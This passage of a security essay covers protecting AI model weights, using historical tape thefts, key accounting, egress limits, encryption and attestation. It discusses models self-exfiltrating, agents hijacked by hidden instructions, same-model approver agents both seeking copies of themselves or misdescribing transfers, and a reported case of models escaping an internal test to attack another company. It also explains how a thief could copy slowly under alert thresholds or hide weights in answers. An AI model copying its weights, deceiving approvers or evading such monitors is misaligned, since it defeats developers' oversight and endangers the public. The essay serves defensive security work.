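The registry now has an entry for the new copy, with the names of a requester and an approver. Matching reads with approvals would not reveal the theft, because this read has an approval. The system correctly enforced two-party authorization between accounts, but it did not check that two different people controlled them.

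The developer can prevent this by giving the security team control over accounts and roles, and by requiring an existing approver to confirm each new approver in person. Under Clark and Wilson's last rule, anyone on the security team who can appoint approvers should not be able to request a transfer or read the weights. Otherwise, the same problem would exist within the security team.

A cloud company complicates this division. Its administrators control the machines that run the developer's software, so the developer's internal rules do not bind them. But the company keeps storage records that the developer's engineers cannot edit, so it is a more independent librarian than anyone on the developer's staff.

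Emergencies make any of these rules harder to follow, as they did when the US tax service wanted its operators to fetch tapes on weekends without a librarian. The developer can make a narrower exception for weights. An engineer repairing a failed service at three in the morning needs to restart instances of the model, possibly alone. It is hard to think of a failure that would require the engineer to send the weights to a new destination before a second person woke up.

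### What the European code asks for

The European Commission's Code of Practice comes closest to least privilege. Appendix 4.3 calls on developers to explicitly authorize only the people and programs that need access to unreleased weights, and to enforce this with multi-factor authentication and the six-monthly review of access. It also calls for limiting how many people can access the weights without going through a hardened interface (one with protections such as a cap on the rate of output), but does not suggest a number.

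If a developer relies only on a review every six months, an engineer who changes teams the day after one could keep access to the weights for nearly half a year. The developer can prevent most such cases by removing access automatically when someone changes jobs, and use the review to find the ones the software missed. The NSA's experience suggests that the reviewer should also build a new list each time from the permissions the systems actually grant, because a list of people who are supposed to have access will omit forgotten accounts.

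Appendix 4.4, on insiders, calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights. The checks extend to people with access to the systems that manage permissions, which would cover the administrator in the example above. It is less clear whether a cloud company's technician counts as the developer's contractor. The appendix also calls for training on recognising and reporting insider threats.

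None of the security measures listed in the Code requires a second approver or prevents one person from holding two incompatible jobs. A developer could follow the listed authorization measures and still let each of five carefully vetted employees export the weights alone. If each employee has a 98 percent chance of being honest, the chance that at least one of the five is dishonest is about 10 percent. If an export required two of them, the relevant risk would be that at least two are dishonest, which has a chance of about 0.4 percent. Because exports are rare, requiring a second approver would add little work, so the lack of this requirement is a gap in the Code.

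If a developer has approvers, Appendix 4.5 offers a way to test them. It calls for periodic "personnel integrity testing", which could include sending approvers improper requests to see whether they refuse. Such tests need to be frequent to be informative. If approvers refuse all 20 planted requests in a year, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that they would accept fewer than about 14 percent of similar requests.

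### When AI agents do the operating

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. If a developer asked one to find out why a training run had slowed down, it could write a test program, schedule it, choose a checkpoint and run the test within a few minutes. It would then be doing the jobs of programmer, scheduler, librarian and operator, like the man in the Dutch fraud.

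The European Commission's Code treats models as possible insiders. Appendix 4.4 covers sabotage by a model and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. Background checks don't work on models, so the listed protection against self-exfiltration is to run them in sandboxes, isolated environments such as virtual machines. An agent is also software, so one that needs access to the weights would need its own authorization and a check every six months.

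The developer can divide the work among agents by giving them separate credentials. The agent that writes a test program could not start it on a machine holding weights, and the agent that starts programs could not change code. This limits the damage if someone hijacks one agent, for instance by hiding an instruction in a file it reads.

Approval is harder because it depends on who counts as a party. If an engineer tells an agent to request an export and then approves the request, only one person has agreed to it. An agent should therefore count as the same party as whoever instructs it. Under that rule, a second engineer who sets up an agent to approve requests automatically has written a policy rather than approved any particular export, and someone should examine it as a policy.

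Now suppose one agent requests the export, another approves it, and both run the same model. Two human approvers help because they tend to make different mistakes. Say each agent has a 1 percent chance of accepting a cleverly disguised improper instruction. If their errors were independent, both would accept it 0.01 percent of the time. If the second agent accepts half of the instructions that fool the first, the figure is 0.5 percent, 50 times higher. If it accepts all of them, the figure is 1 percent, the same as with one agent.

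The case for counting the two agents as separate parties is that they see different inputs. One may have spent hours reading files that contain a hidden instruction, while the other sees only a short request form. The second may well refuse the request, even though it has the same weights. Developers should use this separation because it helps protect against hijacking.

Having one AI agent approve another's requests does little against a fault that comes from training if both agents run the same model. If that model has learned to seek copies of itself outside the developer's control, both agents will have learned it. An engineer who can alter the model's training or standing instructions can also influence both at once. For these risks, the two agents resemble one employee with two accounts. Using a different developer's model as the approver would reduce the overlap, though models trained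 on similar material may still share weaknesses, and one administrator may control both agents.

A person should therefore give the deciding approval for an export, with an agent's approval as an extra check. This is practical because software can match routine loads with the schedule, and exports to a new destination might happen only a few times a month, so a person can read every request.

The person approving a transfer needs reliable information about it. An AI agent that is trying to get a transfer approved, or that has misunderstood its task, may describe a full copy of the model as a routine backup. The transfer program should therefore fill in the source, destination, size and hash on the approval form, and the agent should be able to enter only the reason.

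## Copying without removing

A charge-out shows that a reel has left the library, and a count shows that one is missing. Neither gives any sign that someone has read a reel and written its contents onto another. The fifth premise, that taking the data means taking the object, makes this seem harmless. The reasoning that leads from full shelves to safe data has four steps:

1. A reel can be in only one place at a time.
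2. Anyone who wants to take the data has to take the reel.
3. Every reel in the catalogue is in its slot.
4. Therefore nobody has taken the data.

A reel can be in only one place, and a count can establish that every slot is full on the day of the count. That does not rule out theft, because a thief can copy a reel instead of taking it. The weekly payroll run read one tape and wrote another, and centres routinely made duplicates for their vaults. A thief could use the same drives to make an unauthorized copy and return the original to its slot by morning.

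### The night shift at Encyclopaedia Britannica

Around 1970, Encyclopaedia Britannica accused three of its night-shift computer operators of copying a customer list, according to Porter's October 1974 newspaper article *Criminals con the computer*. The company alleged that they copied nearly three million names from the file of its "most valued" customers and sold them to a direct-mail advertiser. It valued the list at $3 million and sued for $4 million.

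The article does not report the outcome of the suit or whether the file was on tape, though a list of that size would usually have been kept on tape. Donn Parker, a researcher at Stanford Research Institute who collected cases of computer crime, thought newspaper accounts were usually inaccurate. In *Manual for Investigation of Computer-Related Incidents of Intentionally Caused Losses* (1973), he advised investigators to class any incident they knew only from the press as unverified. By that standard, the Britannica case is an unverified accusation.

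If the accusation was true, Britannica still had its list afterwards. It was no longer the only one that did, but an inventory would not show that. Separating the librarian's job from the operators' would not have helped much either. An operator who has the customer tape on a drive for an approved job can copy it without deceiving the librarian, because the tape goes out and comes back as the record says.

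### Ten tapes at Los Alamos

Courts and government agencies documented the later case of Wen Ho Lee much more thoroughly. Lee was a scientist in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one felony count of mishandling nuclear weapons data. According to the FBI director's *Statement for the Record*, Lee moved the data out of the division's classified computer system and then downloaded it to a portable tape at a location he knew was not secure. He put data on ten tapes in all, and that data included the exact dimensions and geometry of US nuclear weapons.

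Time's *The Long Way Home* describes how prosecutors said Lee copied the files. He first moved copies to an unsecured part of the laboratory's computer storage. He then went to another division and borrowed a colleague's computer, which had a device for making backup tapes. Each tape was about the size of a video cassette. FBI agents found three of them in his office.

Nobody has publicly accounted for the other seven. Lee told investigators he had thrown them in the laboratory's trash in 1999. The FBI dug more than ten tapes out of a New Mexico landfill, but none of them were his, according to NNBW's *The mystery deepens; the tapes aren't found*. Officials acknowledged they had no physical evidence to disprove his account.

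The government never charged Lee with espionage. It indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling information which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, was not classified at the time. The FBI director's statement calls the same material Secret Restricted Data. Stephen Younger, the head of the laboratory's nuclear weapons work, testified that in the wrong hands the codes could "change the global strategic balance", but added that someone would have to know how to use them (Specter, 2000, *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee*).

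Lee copied files onto ten tapes and left the originals in place, so an inventory of the laboratory's existing tapes and disks would have found nothing missing. According to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2000), investigators discovered the downloads only after the laboratory had dismissed Lee for security violations. The same laboratory's 2004 count, by contrast, raised an alarm over two disks that had never existed.

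### What it took to copy a tape

Copying a large file in 1970 took enough machine time and tape to give the centre a chance to notice. Suppose a file holds three million customer entries of 100 characters each, or 300 MB. A 2,400-foot reel recorded at 1,600 characters per inch holds at most 46 MB, so the copy needs at least seven reels. A drive that moves tape at 75 inches per second takes over six minutes to read a full reel. The job would therefore need two drives, seven blank reels, and at least 45 minutes of machine time, plus the time to change and rewind the tapes.

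| What the copy needed | Where it might show | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Tape drives | Mount messages on the console; the catalogue's record of the last job and drive | Someone used a drive on another computer |
| Machine time | The log of jobs and the bills to departments | The copying passed for part of a routine job |
| Blank tapes | The list of scratch tapes | Someone brought in a tape from outside |

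Counting the blank, or scratch, tapes could reveal a copy that counting the valuable tapes would miss. Suppose a centre has 400 scratch tapes on 1 June. During the month it buys 100 more, 250 old tapes expire and become reusable, and approved jobs write on 300. On 30 June it should have 400 + 100 + 250 − 300 = 450 scratch tapes. If the clerk finds 443, seven tapes are missing, enough to hold the customer list, and no approved job accounts for them.

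Tape management software already kept the list of tapes available for reuse, so a centre could make this check with little extra effort. But the check works only if the centre's other records are good. The Internal Revenue Service's Kansas City centre could not find 738 of its tapes in 1976, so seven missing blanks there would not have stood out. The check also cannot detect a copy made on a tape bought in a shop.

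Lee's case suggests that the scarcity of tape drives gave little protection. He apparently had to go to another division to find one, but a colleague let him use it. If the laboratory had recorded who used that drive and which blank tapes went into it, an auditor could have asked him to produce ten cassettes.

Porter counted nearly 175 known cases of computer crime in this period, most of which had nothing to do with copying tapes. Parker, who had analysed the recorded cases, concluded that normal security precautions and accounting controls had exposed hardly any of them. Nearly all came to light by chance. In almost half, the criminal had worked with someone else, which weakens any control that depends on one employee noticing what another does. Some experts estimated that 100 crimes went undiscovered for every one discovered, but that can only be a guess.

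One of Porter's cases involved no tape. An employee of a time-sharing company, which rented computer time to many customers at once, got into a competitor's system and extracted a program worth $25,000. The competitor could have counted its reels and blanks afterward without finding a discrepancy. Once a computer had an outside connection, a thief could use his own drive and storage at the other end.

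### How long two terabytes take to leave

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second can send it in 16,000 seconds, about 4.4 hours. The table also gives times for a version that stores each weight in four bits, which takes up a quarter of the space.

| Speed of the connection | 2 TB, two bytes per weight | 0.5 TB, four bits per weight |
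|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

At the top rate in the table, a thief could copy the weights overnight, while the staff are away. At 10 megabits per second, copying the full-precision version would take more than two weeks, giving the security team that long to notice. A smaller version that is nearly as good would take less time to copy, so a limit that looks safe for the master copy may be too high for the smaller one.

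The size of the weights gives much less protection against someone who can connect a storage device. A thief would have needed a truck to carry the model on 9-track reels. An LTO-9 cartridge, a type of tape that went on sale in 2021, fits in a coat pocket and holds 18 TB without compression, enough for nine copies of the model. A drive writing 400 MB per second could make one copy in 83 minutes.

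### Making the way out scarce

Drives and blank tapes were scarce because they cost money. A developer can create a similar scarcity by limiting egress, the flow of data out of a controlled network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB from it over the network, whatever method they used. At a limit of 10 GB a day, copying out a 2 TB model would take 200 days.

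Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported "preliminary" egress controls around the systems that hold the company's weights. These controls limit outgoing traffic, and security systems can block flows that look unusual. Of more than 100 security controls, Anthropic singled this one out as more particular to protecting weights. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that an intruder who had taken over much of its systems would still find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed. It also found that setting the limits forced it to work out where its data was flowing, which helped it detect other problems.

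The report gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot place Anthropic in the table above. The 2025 standard also excludes theft by sophisticated insiders, the people most like the Britannica operators. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Two-party authorization would still hinder these insiders, especially since each permission expires automatically, but Anthropic does not promise that the standard would stop them.

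The physical limit in the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is harder to lift than a software setting, which an administrator can change. It is meant to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attempt. It depends on the weights being much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave. Where they are not, the draft calls for other controls.

Developers can do much to make the assumption true. The draft suggests moving systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. A program inside can also summarize results before sending them out, or send only a model's final answer without its working notes. The US government control that the draft builds on also calls for exfiltration tests. For example, a developer could try to send out a 2 TB file of random numbers and see how much gets through before the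 transfer stops.

An alert goes off below the limit and gives people a reason to investigate. Suppose a research server normally sends out 20 GB a day. Sending 2 TB in one night would equal 100 days of normal traffic and set off almost any alert. But if the alert triggers only when daily traffic doubles, a thief could send just under 20 GB extra a day and finish in a little over 100 days. Alerts therefore push a thief to copy slowly, and the limit determines how slowly.

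Neither measure detects a copy that stays inside the network. Free storage space is the closest match to the stock of blank tapes. Copying the master to a research server uses 2 TB of it, and a developer could look for the loss by comparing the space in use with the total size of known files. But the signal is weak, because 2 TB is only 0.02 percent of a 10-petabyte storage system whose contents change all day, while seven missing reels out of 450 are 1.6 percent of the stock. The scan for files that look like weights is a better way to find such a copy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, recommends detecting exfiltration as well as finding and correcting improper storage, but it does not report how far Google has got with either.

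### Serving a model already sends data out

A developer that sells access to a model cannot close its outgoing connection, because it needs that connection to send answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) states that the traffic in and out of a provider's data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. Sending 300 GB of answers a day requires an average rate of about 28 megabits per second. An intruder who could replace those answers with pieces of the model could send 2 TB in less than a week, and the total traffic would look normal.

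This objection is serious for the machines that serve customers, but much less so for the rest. The servers that hold the master, the backups and the research versions don't serve customers, so a developer can give them a far lower limit, as long as it keeps them on a separate network.

One remedy for the serving machines is to shrink the legitimate traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that ordinary text compresses very well, while weights generally do not. If answers shrink to a tenth of their size, the developer can cut the limit from 300 GB a day to 30 GB without turning away any customers. The 2 TB model would then take 67 days to copy out instead of seven. The paper also outlines a layered arrangement in which a less capable model writes the full text and puts questions to the most capable model, which replies with only a few bits. The most capable model could then have an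 extremely tight limit, though customers would get its help only indirectly.

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the model's answers for hidden data. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token and using a random number to select one. If the server has to use random numbers that the developer can reproduce, a second machine can repeat the calculation and check whether the model would have chosen the same token. Even machines that haven't been tampered with occasionally produce different tokens because of tiny differences in their arithmetic, so the method estimates how likely each token was under normal operation. An intruder who hides data in the answers has to change some tokens, and can avoid detection only by choosing ones that those differences could plausibly have produced.

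In tests with a model of 30 billion weights, the check reduced the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5 percent, with false alarms in fewer than 1 percent of cases. For a 1 TB model and about 1 TB of traffic a day, the estimated time needed to steal the weights rose from about one day to more than 200. The largest model tested was much smaller than a frontier model, and the result depends on the checking machine being free of intruders. That machine also has to run the model, so the registry must record one more copy of the weights.

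The limit also has to cover the whole site's combined traffic, to stop an attacker who spreads the copying across many servers. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the model from each. With a 2 TB model, each server would send only 200 MB, which no sensible limit for a single server would stop.

Whether 200 days is long enough depends on what the thief wants. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a model may have lost its value by the time a very slow theft is complete. That is plausible if the thief is a commercial rival, since a better model may be free to download by then. It is less reassuring if the model has a rare and dangerous skill, because it could still do harm when two generations old.

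Customers can also learn something about the weights without breaking in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes earlier research showing that queries alone can, over time, reveal a model's approximate weights or details of its structure. A rival may also train a new model on the answers. The paper suggests that developers may need to detect such attempts and limit how fast a customer can query. An egress limit offers little protection here because the attacker receives only genuine answers, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude the case where a model gives away its own weights as part of its normal behaviour.

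### When the weights have to travel by hand

A tight limit also blocks the developer's own transfers, so the draft standard has the developer send large ones on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues also forbid direct network connections between the protected enclaves that hold weights, and concede that this may rule out training one model across several sites.

Under these rules, the argument from full shelves would partly hold again, because a full copy could leave quickly only on a physical object that someone has to carry past a guard. But the developer would need to count blank drives and cartridges, since the original would stay where it was. The developer would number each blank when it arrived, keep the machines that can write to it in one room, and record which blank went into which machine. If 40 numbered drives came in and only 39 can be accounted for, someone should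 look for the other one.

Counting drives has the same weakness as counting blank tapes. A drive bought from a shop has no number in the developer's record, and a 2 TB drive can be smaller than a phone. The count is useful only if staff cannot bring in their own devices or if the machines are set up to block writing to them. The draft standard already requires wireless equipment to be removed from secure areas and two people to be present. A developer with an ordinary office and a fast internet connection would gain little from counting drives.

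### Known leaks, and the absence of known thefts

Both weight leaks that RAND lists involved models the developer had already given to others. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. In January 2024 a model that turned out to be Mistral's appeared on the sharing site Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized version of an older model.

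Neither company was missing a file after the leaks. An egress limit on their own servers would not have prevented them, because the companies had approved the transfers to the recipients. The limit would have had to be on the recipients' machines, which the developers did not control. Mensch said the leaked copy had a watermark. Marking copies can help trace a leak, but nobody could withdraw either model once strangers had downloaded it.

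No theft of a frontier developer's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed since then. The incidents that made news in 2026 were not weight thefts. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems in July, and that OpenAI then disclosed that its own models had carried it out after escaping an internal test. If a model in a test can reach another company's computers, data can probably leave the same way, so a developer should put an egress limit on its test machines too.

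The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that there have been none. A developer may learn of a theft only if the model turns up somewhere else, and a thief who wants to use it privately has good reason to hide it. A developer that finds out may stay silent for commercial reasons, unless it has agreed to report breaches, as signatories of the European code have. By contrast, investigators searching for the seven Los Alamos tapes at least knew that the copies existed and how many to look for.

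## Counting encryption keys instead of copies

An inventory can't count a copy that a thief has made and taken away, but a developer can try to make such a copy useless by encrypting every stored copy of the weights and guarding the keys. Encryption uses a secret number, called a key, to turn a file into data that look random, and only someone with the right key can recover the file. The developer can then tolerate some doubt about how many encrypted copies exist, as long as it knows where the keys are. In 2005, a series of lost tape shipments pushed several American companies towards the same idea.

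### Backup tapes lost in 2005

Bank of America backed up the accounts of a US government charge card every day and sent the tapes to a recovery site across the country. In December 2004 some of the tapes disappeared on the way. The bank waited for permission from federal law enforcement before announcing the loss on 25 February 2005, according to CNN/Money's *BofA* (2005). Barbara Desoer, a senior executive, told the Senate Banking Committee the next month that the tapes covered about 1.2 million cardholders, and confirmed that 900,000 of them were in the military. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senator Collins Calls for Greater Protection of Federal Employee’s Private Information* gives figures of five tapes and an estimated 1.6 million people.

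Citigroup's consumer finance division and the media company Time Warner lost tapes that spring. The table compares the three cases, using Desoer's testimony, CBS News' *Bank Loses 3.9M Customers' Data* and Computerwoche's *Missing backup tapes spur encryption at Time Warner*.

| Company | People affected | Had it encrypted the tapes? | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | About 1.2 million cardholders | It would not say | Sent tapes by ground transport to a different site, without the courier |
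| Citigroup | 3.9 million customers | Unclear; an executive called them difficult to decode | Planned to send the data electronically, in encrypted form, from July |
| Time Warner | About 600,000 current and former employees | Apparently not, or not all 40 | Promised to encrypt all backup tapes |

Bank Systems & Technology reported that Bank of America would not discuss encryption, but the publication's *Bank of America Loses Department of Defense Employee Data* called the data unencrypted. Storage experts quoted in Boulton's (2005) *Bank Data Leak Jump-Starts Encryption Talk* also inferred that it was unencrypted, reasoning that the bank probably would not have needed to announce the loss if it had encrypted the tapes.

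Desoer argued that the missing tapes were hard to read anyway, because they belonged to a larger set and reading them took special equipment, special software and knowledge of how the bank had split up the data. That would stop someone who found the tapes by chance, but a thief could buy the equipment or recruit someone who knew the system. Senator Jim Bunning asked what would prevent someone from holding the data for a year or more and then using it. The bank was monitoring the accounts, but that is poor protection against a thief who waits. Encryption is much better, because the tapes stay unreadable for as long as the key stays secret.

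Better handling alone could not have solved the problem. Citigroup had already started requiring couriers to process data shipments by hand after data on about 120,000 Japanese customers fell out of a truck with an open back door. But a UPS worker reportedly scanned a summary document instead of each box. The tapes left on 2 May, and nobody noticed they were missing until 20 May. At the broker Ameritrade, a carrier had moved tapes into a different box, which broke on a conveyor belt. Four tapes fell out and staff found three. The company's technology chief was almost certain that the fourth, with data on 200,000 clients, was still in the building, probably in the rubbish, but he said the company had to assume the worst.

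Iron Mountain, the storage firm that lost Time Warner's tapes, had a good record by ordinary standards. It made more than five million pickups and deliveries a year with over 99.999 percent reliability, according to *Iron Mountain Admits Tape Loss, Recommends Encryption* (Shread, 2005). That rate would allow up to 50 failures a year, and the firm admitted to four losses between January and late April. But one of those losses exposed the data of 600,000 people, and Iron Mountain sensibly advised its customers to encrypt their data.

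Not every company encrypted its tapes. Bank of New York Mellon later lost a box of unencrypted tapes with the details of 4.5 million customers, as *BONY data tapes lost in Transit* reported. The storage firm's truck had a broken lock, and the driver had left it unattended several times.

These companies could tell that tapes were missing but not whether anyone had read them. If the tapes had been encrypted, each company would have lost only a backup. The companies would also have had to protect the encryption keys. Armed forces had been keeping account of such keys for decades.

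### From key tape to electronic keys

Military cipher machines need a fresh key every day, week or month. US forces long distributed many of these keys on punched tape wound inside a canister. An operator pulled out one segment, loaded its key into the machine and later destroyed the segment. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) explains the letters printed on the tape. "AA" means 31 daily keys with one copy of each, and "BB" means five weekly keys with three copies of each.

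Every canister also has a title, an edition and a serial number, such as USKAT D 2333, edition BC, serial 18. Two ships can exchange messages only if they hold the same key, so many canisters of one edition contain identical tape but have different serial numbers. The edition therefore corresponds roughly to a hash in a register of weights, and the serial number corresponds to a copy number.

A code on the accounting reports determines how closely the Navy follows each item:

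| Code | Type of material | How the Navy accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical | By serial number, to a central office, from production to destruction |
| 2 | Physical | By quantity, to the central office, from production to destruction |
| 4 | Physical | By quantity, locally, once the holder has confirmed receipt |
| 6 | Electronic | To the central office, from production to destruction |
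| 7 | Electronic | Locally, at the facility that generated it |

The U.S. Army uses codes 1 and 2 in the same way. It also requires holders to take periodic inventories of reportable material and reconcile them with its central office, according to a U.S. Army course text. A custodian therefore has to deceive someone elsewhere to hide a missing canister, whereas a tape librarian with full control of the catalogue could hide a missing tape without doing so. The Navy audits each account every 24 months, and account managers assess themselves twice a year in between.

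Electronic keys made serial numbers much less useful, because anyone who copied a numbered key would copy its number too. The Navy therefore reserved accounting numbers for electronic keys designated "copy none, move once". Such a key is like a canister, since the rules allow only one to exist and it can change hands only once. Other electronic keys have a title and an edition but no individual number.

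The Navy also requires approval for some copying, whereas a tape library's charge-out covered only carrying an object. Under the Navy's manual, loading a key from tape into the key management computer to send it outside the account is reproduction, and the authority that controls the key must approve it. When staff put electronic keys on a disk or other removable medium for issue, the medium normally gets its own title and a code of 1 or 4, so it becomes an accountable object again. The loose hard drives at the FBI's destruction facility had no such inventory entry.

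This is a precedent for extending custody from objects to files, and an AI developer could copy most of it. However, the manual only sets out rules and provides no evidence of how well the fleet followed them. The US tax service also had sensible rules for its tapes but did not always follow them.

The keys also protect different things. A naval key expires, and the Navy can withdraw it early if it suspects theft, which it calls emergency supersession. The thief can then read only messages sent under the old key. Model weights stay the same for as long as the model is worth stealing. A developer can re-encrypt its seven copies under new keys within hours, but anyone who already took a copy and the old key can still decrypt that copy.

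### What changes for the seven copies

Suppose the developer in the earlier example encrypts each of copies 01 to 07 under a separate key and adds a register of keys alongside its registry of copies. For each key, the register lists the copy it opens, the device that holds the key, the people who can approve its release and every release so far.

An engineer's unauthorized read of a cloud region's copy is hard to spot among thousands of routine reads, but it now yields only half a terabyte of unreadable data. The engineer also needs the key to use that data, so the developer can concentrate on matching key releases with expected starts. Giving each region its own key also helps, because a thief with the encrypted file from region East and the key for region West cannot open the file.

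But a key is much easier to steal than a model, because it is too small for any limit on outgoing data to stop. At 10 megabits per second, half a terabyte of weights takes 4.6 days to send. A 256-bit key takes about 26 millionths of a second, and a thief could also write it on paper as 64 letters and digits.

The developer therefore still needs the limit, and it should apply to encrypted weights as well as readable ones. If the developer treats stored files as harmless because they are encrypted and lets them move freely, a thief could take one and wait for a chance to steal the key, much as Senator Bunning feared with the bank's tapes.

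### How a machine earns the key

A person who hands out keys can give one to the wrong machine. *Attestation* lets software decide which machines get keys, using better evidence. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area that a processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the administrator's tools. The processor signs a statement that describes its own hardware and identifies the program running in that area by a measurement, in effect a hash of the software.

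In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI programs inside such environments, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for this. It is meant for developers whose customers want to run a valuable model on their own machines. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says that "WCM protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). He describes the procedure in more detail in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

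The developer and a custodian, who runs the service that releases keys, first sign a manifest. It identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving programs and the evidence the hardware has to supply. Applied to copy 07, which the developer has lent to an outside evaluator, the exchange would run like this:

1. The serving program starts in the protected area of the evaluator's server. The weights on the server's disk are still encrypted.
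2. The program asks the custodian's service, called the key broker, for a challenge, a value that the broker will accept only once.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of transport keys. Anyone can use the public one to lock a message, but only the private one, which stays in the protected area, can unlock it.
4. The processor signs evidence that ties together the challenge, the program's measurement and the public transport key. If the manifest calls for it, the GPU (the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic) supplies evidence too.
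5. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to a chipmaker it trusts, that nobody has revoked the certificates, that the challenge is fresh and that the measurement is on the approved list.
6. If every check succeeds, the broker locks the weights' key with the public transport key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
7. The program unlocks the key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

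The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing old evidence. The transport key protects against an attacker's machine forwarding fresh evidence from an uncompromised one. The broker would approve the evidence but encrypt its reply so that only the uncompromised machine could decrypt it.

Permission also expires, and the program must renew it at a set interval or stop serving and wipe the key. Software can therefore enforce a due date on a loan of weights, whereas BMC's tape software could only record when a reel was due back. The recall works only on a compliant machine, because wiping the key does not affect a readable copy that someone has already extracted.

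### What OPAQUE tested

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Two independent builds of its software were identical across 5,948 files, according to Pogorelec. Matching builds help outsiders check that a program corresponds to its published code, but they are not evidence that the code is secure.

The reference software passed all 91 cases in the public test suite, which has 32 cases at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. The cases cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the record of which models derive from which.

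Those tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the serving program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder for the key and no protected hardware. When Siddique ran it, the broker released the placeholder to a program with an approved measurement and refused a program with a different measurement.

Outsiders can therefore confirm that the rules work as written, but they must either trust OPAQUE's account of the hardware runs or repeat the runs on their own machines. The Agentic AI Foundation article calls the suite a self-test rather than an independent certification, and warns that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that a real server has wiped its memory.

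The hardware run was also small compared with what a frontier model would need. An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory, so even the half-terabyte version in the example would need at least seven. The broker would have to check each one, and the chips would have to protect the data they send one another.

### Encryption in the European code

Three points in Appendix 4.2 of the European Commission's Code of Practice deal with encryption, and each covers a different stage:

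- *In transit and at rest.* Developers should always encrypt weights in transport and storage "as appropriate", with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip built into a computer.
- *In temporary storage.* They should decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.
- *In use.* They should apply confidential computing "as appropriate", using attested trusted execution environments in hardware.

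The clause on temporary storage is the most useful for an inventory. If readable weights exist only in memory, a server stolen from its rack contains only encrypted files, as long as the thief cannot get the keys. That would largely solve the earlier problem of the faulty machine that leaves a cloud region with the weights still on its disk.

The storage clause is harder to apply. "Always" conflicts with "as appropriate", which a developer could use to justify leaving a research server unencrypted. A TPM also belongs to a single computer, while 200 instances in a region need to open the same copy. Something has to deliver the key to each instance, and the clause does not specify how a developer should control that delivery.

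The Code also has no register of keys. Its registry covers the places that store weights, so a developer could list them all and still not know how many copies of a key its engineers had saved in scripts and password managers. The Navy's code 6, which tracks an electronic key from production to destruction, would fill that gap with little extra work.

### Where the chain of keys ends

The key that encrypts the weights is also a file, so a thief can copy it without anything going missing. A developer can encrypt that key with a second, and the second with a third, but a thief can copy those too. The chain has to end at a key that nobody can read out. Hardware security modules are built to create such a key internally and use it on request, and they have no command that reveals it.

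The Navy's equipment works on a similar principle. Its key processor generates some keys that users never encounter directly, including one that protects the local database, which staff must replace at least every 92 days. When staff load certain other keys into the processor, they record them as destroyed, under the heading "filled in end equipment", and the paperwork for those keys ends.

The fifth premise is then true again, because taking the key means taking the module. A developer with four modules can number and count them, and an empty slot in the rack means a missing module, just as it meant a missing tape in a tape library.

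This argument is weaker in practice because the developer can't safely keep the key in only one module. If that module fails, the developer can no longer decrypt any encrypted copy of the model. It therefore needs a second module with the same key, and the first must be able to transfer the key under tight control. The register should show every module that holds the key and every transfer between them.

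An intruder may also be able to steal a key without taking the module. With an administrator's password, the intruder can use the module to unlock the key for copy 04 and then take the unlocked key. The module stays in its rack, just as a reel stayed in the library after a night-shift operator copied it. Counting modules must therefore be combined with logging their use and having a second person approve unusual requests. Attestation also helps because the broker sends the key only in a form that the approved program can open, so a person with a password never sees it.

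### The weights still have to be decrypted

A processor needs the actual values of the weights, so any machine that runs the model has to decrypt them. A trusted execution environment is supposed to keep the decrypted weights from the machine's owner, but it cannot protect them from the program that uses them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation article, an approved program can still export the weights if it contains an export function. The environment's measurement shows which program is running, but someone must have examined that program beforehand to know whether it can export the weights.

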